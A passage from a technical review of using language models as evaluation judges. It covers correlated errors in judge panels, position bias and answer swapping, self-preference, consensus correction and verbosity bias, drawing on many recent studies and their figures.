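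Kohli also estimated how well the same nine judges would have done if they had voted independently. For the ChaosNLI items, Kohli measured each judge's pattern of errors at each level of human disagreement, then drew random votes from those patterns 10,000 times per item. The table compares the results.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
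|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulation. It was as accurate as its best member on MNLI and less accurate than its best member on the other three datasets. Some members lowered the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

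All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Judges whose errors were independent would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity is still informative, since the panel was right only 63% of the time when at least one judge disagreed.

Some of these mistakes are debatable. Every judge missed the most common human label on 51 MNLI items, but 36 of those were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. The judges leaned heavily toward "contradiction", which they chose in about half of these cases.

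### Adding judges and changing the prompt

A much larger panel hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three ChaosNLI datasets. By Kohli's formula, the 32 models together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models were.

The count is higher when Li and colleagues compare how the panel's votes split with how the 100 human labels split. A panel scores well on this measure if, for example, it divides 60 to 40 where people did. The 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random, and extending the curve to an unlimited number of similar models gives only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

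Kohli then reran the nine judges on MNLI under different conditions:

| Condition | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

Rewording and changing the temperature made almost no difference, while step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. Kohli suggests that the models reason in similar ways and so amplify each other's errors, but didn't examine their reasoning to check.

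Each rerun changed the prompt for all nine judges at once. The results show that the correlation isn't specific to one wording, but not what happens when judges in the same panel get different wordings, as in opinion fuzzing. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the order of the options for one judge at a time. Some of that judge's labels changed, but in 86 of 91 combinations of model and dataset, its deviations from the human labels stayed more similar to the other judges' than if the same share of labels had changed at random. Neither study tried personas, which Kohli names as one change that might alter the correlation.

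### Smarter ways to combine votes

Kohli tested three alternatives to a simple majority vote. One, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without using correct labels. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Another, weighting judges by their accuracy, requires correct labels and raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Neither of these methods closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel on any dataset.

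The third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI it scored 2.5 points lower than a simple majority vote. When all the judges choose the same wrong label, no set of weights can recover the right one.

Choosing a panel's judges more carefully may work better than reweighting them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more diverse by the team's measure and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They replaced judges that ranked in the top six individually with ones that ranked 15th or lower, because the strongest models mostly duplicated one another. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team chose and scored the panels on the same items. The method also needs human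 labels.

### A panel that beat every member

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon got a better result from a panel with about the same number of effective votes. The panel checked whether a product description supports a claim about the product, such as "color: silver". Its 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, labeled 12,726 products as correct, incorrect or unknown. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives the panel about 2.6 effective votes. The majority vote still matched the reference labels in 95% of cases, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

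A majority can beat its best judge even when the number of effective votes is low. If nine judges are all wrong about the same 10% of items and make independent mistakes on a tenth of the rest, each is right 81% of the time. The correlation between their errors is 0.47, which gives 1.9 effective votes, but the majority is right 90% of the time because voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes. The number of effective votes describes how much the errors overlap on average. Whether the majority beats its best judge also depends on which errors overlap and how much the judges differ in ability.

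However, the reference labels favored Amazon's panel. When the panel's majority agreed with the label from the program that generated the data, the team accepted that label without human review. This settled 89% of the cases, and a single judge that correctly disagreed with one of these labels was counted as wrong. An expert who rechecked 400 of them rejected 12, and the team estimates that about 2.1% of all the final labels are wrong. By a rough calculation, the best judge would have to be right on about three quarters of the mislabeled items to match the panel. That seems unlikely, so the panel's advantage is probably real but smaller than three points.

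The study also compares varying the model with varying the prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and at 0.34 between judges that used different models. With three judges, three models sharing one prompt averaged 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. On this task, when only a few calls are possible, varying the model is a better first step than varying the prompt.

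### Panel or best judge?

The original argument for panels was based on a comparison with a judge weaker than the best one available. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. On the Natural Questions dataset, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4.

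GPT-4's problem was partly its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73. The panel also had only a small advantage over its best member, Haiku, leading it by 0.014 on Natural Questions and trailing it by 0.006 on HotpotQA, another question set. The panel did better at ranking chatbots, where its scores correlated at 0.92 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.88 for its best members.

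But finding the best judge requires labels. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, which no one could have worked out from the votes alone. Results from other tasks are an unreliable guide, since judges' ranks changed greatly between benchmarks in Norman and colleagues' study. Without labels, the realistic alternative to a panel is to choose a judge more or less blindly. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on a random pick. A panel is therefore a sensible default for someone without labels, and a test against labels can show whether one judge would do better at lower cost.

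### Where the shared mistakes come from

Hard items make errors overlap even among otherwise unrelated judges. If people disagree about an item, any judge is likely to miss the most common label. Kohli's human comparison gives a rough estimate of this effect. Ten labels drawn at random from each item's 100 human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The draws are independent for any given item, so their errors correlate only because some items are harder than others. These effective vote counts imply an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

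By that comparison, human ambiguity accounts for between a fifth and a half of the models' correlation. This estimate is rough because models don't choose labels the way randomly chosen people do. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Some items apparently lead models to the same mistakes even though people find them clear.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what similar models have in common. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions, including those of 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose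 the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

The random baseline is too low, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. An error in the answer key would also inflate the agreement, since two strong models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic design about 8 points more often, after adjusting for the other factors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models become more alike as they improve, which is a problem for panels made up only of the best ones. Company names can also be misleading. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of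 the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Kohli found that judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies (about 0.44 versus 0.39). The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number to 1.93.

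Shared training data and training methods are both plausible explanations, but the evidence for them is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggested overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback, and the models' shared transformer design as possible causes, but didn't test any of them.

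Those forecasting correlations also overstate how much the models' reasoning overlaps. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who say 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. To separate the possible causes of shared mistakes, researchers would need to train models that differ only in their data or only in their training method, then compare their errors.

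### Preference for one's own output

Some biases differ from model to model, and a mixed panel can dilute them. The clearest example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own text. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models compare definitions from five English dictionaries with definitions written by the same four models. Across 8,000 comparisons, in which the judges weren't shown who wrote each definition, self-preference reached up to 73.3 percentage points. Agreement among the judges was fairly low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.357. Self-preference would contribute to this, since each judge favors a different author.

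If one judge in four raises its own win rate by 73 points and the other three are neutral, its average win rate is still about 18 points too high. A majority vote reduces the effect further when the other judges agree. Excluding each judge from comparisons that involve its own output is simpler. Without this exclusion, the human dictionaries remain at a disadvantage because no judge on the panel wrote them.

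Verga and colleagues found that mixing models reduced this kind of error. They measured how far each judge's accuracy scores for different models departed from human scores. The departures had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the mixed panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the member with the largest spread. On one of the two datasets, each judge overrated its own answers more than any other judge did.

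Excluding the model that wrote an answer from the judging panel may not be enough if related models stay on it. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because they often made the same mistakes. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when the key was wrong.

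### Does pulling judges toward a consensus remove bias?

If judges have different biases, moving each judge's ratings toward the group's average should reduce those biases. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this without human labels. It starts from Elo ratings, a method from chess that raises or lowers a competitor's score after each result. For each comparison, a small neural network takes the two answers and the judge's own answer to the same question as input, then adjusts the result and how much it counts. The team trained the network to bring each of ten judges' ratings closer to the average of all ten.

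A simplified version shows what this can achieve. Suppose judge *k* has bias ε<sub>k</sub>, the average bias is ε̄, and the correction moves each judge part of the way to the average:

$$\varepsilon_k' = \alpha\varepsilon_k + (1-\alpha)\bar{\varepsilon}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that their correction can't increase the sum of the judges' absolute biases. But it doesn't change the average bias. If three judges have biases of +5, +1 and −3, moving each halfway to the average gives +3, +1 and −1. The sum of the absolute biases falls from 9 to 5, while the average stays at +1. If all three start at +2, the correction does nothing. They acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method may reinforce it.

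On 100 new questions with human preferences, the method reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. When the team then removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more, but their correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.51, below the original 0.65. Greater agreement therefore doesn't show that a correction has worked, and an outside check, such as human verdicts, is still necessary.

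The plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, higher than either version. Someone who has already run all ten judges can average their ratings. The correction is more useful for improving a single judge when running the whole panel every time would cost too much.

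## Does the order of the answers decide the verdict?

The order often decides the verdict when two answers are close in quality, but rarely when one is clearly better. The most consistent judges of early 2026 change their verdict on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swap places, while some other judges change it on more than a third of harder pairs. Judging each pair in both orders removes most of this bias, but using more prompt wordings or repeated runs in one fixed order removes none of it.

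### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, studied position bias with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They used three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of runs that return the judge's most common verdict when the prompt stays the same. It equals 1 minus Yagubyan's flip rate.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.
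- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. It is −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer, +1 for one that always picks the second, and 0 for one with no net lean.

The formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but it simplifies when there are no ties. If a judge picks the first position in both orders on a share *F* of pairs, and the second position in both orders on a share *S*, then

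$$\text{consistency} = 1 - F - S, \qquad \text{fairness} = S - F$$

A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect stability and zero consistency. A judge with *F* and *S* both at 20% has a fairness of 0, even though 40% of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped.

The team used answers from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, and compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The table shows six of the judges.

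| Judge | MT-Bench stability | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.22 | 0.69 | +0.29 |
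| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the prompt stayed the same, but it changed 24% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the two answers were swapped, so noise can't be the cause. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same answer in both orders on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and on nearly all the others it picked whichever answer came second. Order had these effects even though the judges were given the standard MT-Bench instruction to ignore it.

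### Close pairs are the most affected

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that predict position bias. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had little effect on it, but the gap in quality between the answers affected it strongly. Judges were most consistent when one answer was much better.

The log-odds formula predicts this, for the same reason that rewording rarely changes a clear verdict. The order can reverse the usual verdict only when the lean is larger than the quality gap.

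However, part of the result follows from how the study measures the gap. It defines the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, calculates the win rate from the judges' own verdicts, and counts each inconsistent pair as half a win. A model whose pairs are all inconsistent therefore gets a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, however good its answers are.

Results from Norman and colleagues support the same conclusion without this problem. They measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict for 17 of their judges. The average was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest judges on JudgeBench, changed its verdict 8% of the time on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, changed its verdict 4% of the time on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench.

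A judge can do much worse when it has to name a winner. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times on 24% of pairs, the lowest share of the four, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, the highest.

### Consistent but biased judges

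Some judges almost always give the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated, but their verdicts still depend heavily on the order of the answers. The table compares four of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench. The first column is an estimate based on the paper's self-consistency figures. The last column is the paper's measure of position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50%.

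| Judge | Two identical runs disagree | Verdict changes after a swap | Reported position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | about 1% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 1% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 11% | 13.7% | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% | 3.5% | 0.038 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini change their verdicts about equally often when the order of the answers is swapped, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini would change most of those verdicts anyway if it were given the same prompt twice, and voting over repeated runs would reduce that noise. Voting would not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its repeated runs already agree.

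The position-bias figures for the first two judges look too high. Without ties, the measure can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, a limit of about 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B. Ties or a different scaling may explain this. The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show which position a judge favors. The gap between the first two columns is better evidence that the order matters.

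Yagubyan reports that the first answer (answer A) won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge (72%, p = 0.024) and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini (59%, not significant). This is weak evidence of position bias. Answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from GPT-4o, so GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The paper also describes the order as random in every run. If so, each answer came first about half the time, and a preference for the first position couldn't explain why answer A won most of the majorities.

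### A GPT-6-generation judge

Newer models still have the bias. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with reasoning turned off, to play students with different preferences and choose between two tutors' answers. The model agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of a sample of comparisons, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 70%.

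In most prompts the first answer is labeled "A", so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter A. Puech and colleagues separated the two by writing four prompts for each comparison, covering both orders and both ways of assigning the letters. They sampled four choices from each prompt and converted the counts to log-odds.

Across five sets of simulated students, the judge favored the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 log-odds, which means it would pick the first of two equally good answers 56% to 62% of the time. It also favored the answer labeled A by 0.13 to 0.23 log-odds. In an ordinary prompt, where the first answer is also labeled A, the two biases would add up to roughly 0.5 or 0.6 log-odds.

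Those averages understate the lean on close pairs. In the development set, the average lean was 0.38, but on 40% of pairs all 16 choices were for the same answer, so their measured lean was zero. The lean on the remaining pairs therefore averages about 0.63.

### Why more wordings don't help and swapping does

Suppose one answer is better by *q* log-odds and the judge favors the first position by *b* log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second. If *q* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, the log-odds are 0.6 and −0.2. The table shows how often the better answer wins in a single call and in a majority vote of 101 independent calls.

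| Order | One call | Majority of 101 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer always first | 65% | over 99% |
| Better answer always second | 45% | 16% |
| Order chosen at random for each call | 55% | 83% |
| No position bias | 55% | 84% |

When the better answer always comes second, averaging more calls makes the judge more reliably wrong. Giving each call a different wording doesn't help, because averaging removes only what differs between wordings, and the bias toward the first answer remains. The average moves toward −0.2, although the true gap is +0.2.

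Averaging over several wordings would help cancel a position bias if some wordings favored the first position and others the second. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026), a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, read two short documents that recommended different words and had to choose one of the words. It leaned toward the first document under all ten wordings, by 0.17 to 0.88 log-odds, so averaging over them would leave a lean of about 0.48. The task isn't quite the same as judging answers, and the test used only 13 pairs of words, but the result shows that wording can change the size of a position bias without changing its direction.

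Swapping the order works because the judge's lean toward one position helps each answer once. In the example, the better answer wins 64.6% of the time in one order and 45.0% in the other. The average is 54.8%, close to the 55.0% an unbiased judge would give. Averaging the log-odds instead of the votes cancels the lean exactly, since (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, which is the unbiased judge's log-odds. Puech and colleagues combine their four prompts this way.

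### When swapping fails

Averaging votes over both orders works less well when the lean is large. A judge that nearly always picks the first answer gives each answer one vote, whatever their quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much of the judge's response to quality survives. Let *D* be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. For close pairs, averaging over both orders multiplies the apparent quality gap by about

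$$1 - D^2$$

In the example, *D* is 0.20, so the judge keeps 96% of its sensitivity to quality. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.80 and keeps only 36%. Its average still favors the better answer, but by much less, so detecting the same difference takes nearly three times as many pairs.

A strong position bias can make a useful judge seem to respond weakly to quality, and some methods for combining judges would then give that judge less weight. For Llama 4 Scout, the sensitivity measured after averaging over both orders was only 54% of the value that Liu and colleagues obtained when they accounted for position. The median across 15 judges was 93%, so the effect is small for most judges.

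Researchers also have to decide what to do with pairs that get different verdicts in the two orders. Dropping them exaggerates the differences between answers. In the example, if the two calls are independent, the verdicts differ on 51% of pairs, and the better answer wins 60% of the remaining pairs, compared with 55% for an unbiased judge. Most of the dropped pairs are close, so a comparison of two similar systems depends on the few pairs where they differ clearly.

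*Calling a pair a tie* when the two orders disagree is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when both orders agree. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the result is identical to averaging the votes, with the same loss of sensitivity. But the number of ties is misleading. In the example, 51% of pairs would become ties although one answer is better in every pair. It is more informative to report separately how often the two orders agreed on a winner, agreed on a tie or disagreed, as *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* does.

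The hardest case is a bias toward the first position that varies with which answer is there. Suppose answer X is better than Y by 0.2 in log-odds, and the judge's bias toward the first position is 0.1 when X is there but 0.7 when Y is there, perhaps because Y has a striking opening. The log-odds for X are then 0.3 when X comes first and −0.5 when Y does, so the average is −0.1 and favors the worse answer. We can't detect this from the two verdicts, because a judge that preferred Y by 0.1 and had a constant bias of 0.4 toward the first position would produce the same numbers.

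The data from gpt-6-luna suggest that such effects exist. The log-odds in the two orders correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72. A constant lean wouldn't lower the correlation, and noise can't explain most of the drop, because swapping the letters left a correlation of about 0.9 with the same number of samples. Averaging the two orders of a pair cancels part of this variation, but it only halves an effect that appears in just one order.

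### Estimating the lean

An alternative to plain averaging is to estimate the position bias together with the quality of the items. Liu and colleagues add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma(\theta_{\text{first}} - \theta_{\text{second}}) + \beta$$

Here *p* is the probability that the judge picks the first answer, θ is the strength of each system, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is its lean toward the first position. The data must record which answer came first, and each judge must make comparisons from which the program can estimate β separately from quality. The simplest way to get these is to show each judge the same pairs in both orders.

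On 65,208 existing judgments from four datasets, adding the position term reduced prediction error (log loss) on new questions by 14% to 23%. It also moved GPT-4 above Claude v1 to the top of the MT-Bench ranking, which matched the ranking from human votes. This was only one swap among six models, so the better predictions are the stronger evidence. *DIAL* (2026) also models display order, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' results closer to human preferences.

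The extra term corrects an order bias that is the same for every pair, but not one that depends on the content of the first answer.

### Do judges lean the same way?

A panel of different models would cancel position bias if about half of them leaned each way. Of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, 11 leaned toward the second answer and four toward the first. The average lean on the fairness scale was 0.12 when direction is ignored and 0.09 when opposite leans cancel, so combining all 15 judges would have removed only about a quarter of the bias.

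Other studies also find that judges often share a direction on a given task, but the direction differs between tasks:

- On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned toward the second one by 2.35 log-odds and GPT-4o-mini by 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. Claude picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on one.
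- On chatbot answers containing advertising, most of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* leaned toward version B. Llama 4 Maverick leaned toward A, and GPT-5.4 had no clear lean.
- On answers in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found the opposite lean. Their judges favored the first position, although the effect varied with the language and the criterion.

A judge's preference for the first or second answer on one task also poorly predicts its preference on another. GPT-4 was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favored the first answer on DevBench, while Gemini 1.0 Pro strongly favored the second answer on MT-Bench and slightly favored the first on DevBench. Choosing judges with opposite preferences would therefore require a new test for every task.

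A mixed panel can reduce position bias, but only if its judges happen to favor opposite positions. Swapping the order of the answers cancels most of each judge's bias, even if nobody knows which position the judge favors, and it need not require extra calls. If five models each judge a pair under four wordings, every model can use two of the wordings with the answers in one order and two with the order reversed, for the same 20 calls.

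## Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Only some judges still prefer a longer answer when the extra text adds nothing. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference. Another study found almost no link between length and verdict for the same models, but it measured something different. People also tend to choose longer answers, so a judge with this bias can still agree well with human votes.

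### Separating length from quality

Longer answers are often better because they explain more and cover more cases, so a judge that picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs may be rewarding the extra content. Verbosity bias is only the part of the preference that the content doesn't justify. A biased judge could also look neutral if the longer answers in a test happen to be worse and it still picks them half the time.

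The most direct test is to pad an answer without adding content and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. Filler that adds nothing is hard to write. Jayarao and colleagues prompt a model to write relevant but redundant sentences, without adding new information or changing the style. Even so, a restatement can make an answer clearer, and obvious repetition makes it worse, so a tie isn't always the right verdict.

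Regression works with ordinary answers. It estimates how much the verdict depends on length after controlling for quality, so the estimate is only as reliable as the measure of quality.

Researchers can also compare the judge's choices with people's choices on the same pairs. This shows whether the judge chooses the longer answer more often than people do, but it can't detect a bias that people share with the judge.

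### The length-controlled win rate

Length became a practical problem with AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The developers randomized the order of the answers but didn't correct for length, because human raters in their data also tended to prefer longer answers.

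Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a developer could exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. Telling the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, they fit

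$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x$$

Here *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The first term is the difference in strength between the two models, as in Bradley-Terry. In the second, ℓ is the length of an answer, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the effect of length for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word counts for less. The third term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average of *p* over all instructions with the second term set to zero.

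Suppose a model is weaker than the baseline by 0.4 log-odds, φ is 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the third term, length adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61 to the log-odds, so the model wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, it would win 40% of the time.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 23–64% to 42–52%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena visitors may also favor long answers, in which case the higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored them more than the visitors do.

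The method assumes that, for a given model and instruction difficulty, longer answers aren't actually better. If a model writes more when it knows more, the regression attributes some of its real quality to length and removes it. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

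They also acknowledge assuming that models should be compared at equal length. A user who wants a short answer might reasonably prefer a model that writes less.

### The same five judges in two tests

By 2026, length seemed to matter much less. Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with the much larger effects reported in 2023 and recommend that validation under standard pairwise instructions no longer focus on verbosity. They caution that they used only one instruction and one measure.

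Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested padding and got a very different result. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Five judges, all of which also appear in Norman and colleagues' study, then compared each expanded answer with the original. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

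| Judge | Net preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28. The first two preferences are clearly real and the third is borderline. The last two are compatible with no preference, so the evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers is weak.

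Soumik also tested whether the judges prefer longer answers when the extra text is useful. In 25 other pairs, a program made the shorter answer by cutting a complete one to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of these pairs. The judges that favored padding could therefore detect missing content, but they also rewarded text that added nothing.

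Both studies used the same models, so the choice of judge can't explain the disagreement. They worded their instructions differently, which might explain some of it. Soumik also tried a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers, but none consistently reduced the preference for length across the judges.

The results probably differ mainly because the tests do. MT-Bench pairs contain real answers that often differ in quality, while Soumik's pairs are nearly equal by design, and a bias matters most when the answers are close in quality. Norman and colleagues also don't hold quality fixed. They cite Dubois and colleagues for their measure, but their raw correlation doesn't adjust for the strength of the models, as Dubois and colleagues' regression does.

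### Why the near-zero correlations are surprising

Bellibatlu and colleagues counted how often people chose the longer answer on MT-Bench, and found that they did so in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 79–85% of pairs without ties. Suppose a judge agrees on 84% of pairs, and its disagreements have nothing to do with length. It would choose the longer answer in

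$$0.70 \times 0.84 + 0.30 \times 0.16 = 64\%$$

of pairs. A judge like that should have a clearly positive correlation with length. Even if it always chose the shorter answer when it disagreed with people, it would still choose the longer one in 54% of pairs. The two studies may have used somewhat different sets of comparisons, but that probably can't account for the whole gap.

The reported correlations are also closer to zero than we would expect from chance. With 2,391 comparisons, a true correlation of zero would typically be measured as about 0.02 above or below zero, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, which makes this less surprising, but the calculation may contain an error. Every pair appeared in both orders, for example, so a real preference would cancel out if the program reversed the verdicts but not the length differences.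 Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let others check.

Even if the correlations are accurate, they don't show that the judges are unbiased. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time because it is usually better, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to length undervalues long answers.

### Other recent evidence

Two comparisons with human choices suggest that a preference for length persists, at least in some judges. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers. When people had rated a pair as a tie and one transcript was at least five tokens (words or word fragments) longer, every judge preferred the longer answer. This had little effect on the ranking of the systems, which still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties were only about 20% of the data, and the bias didn't favor any particular system.

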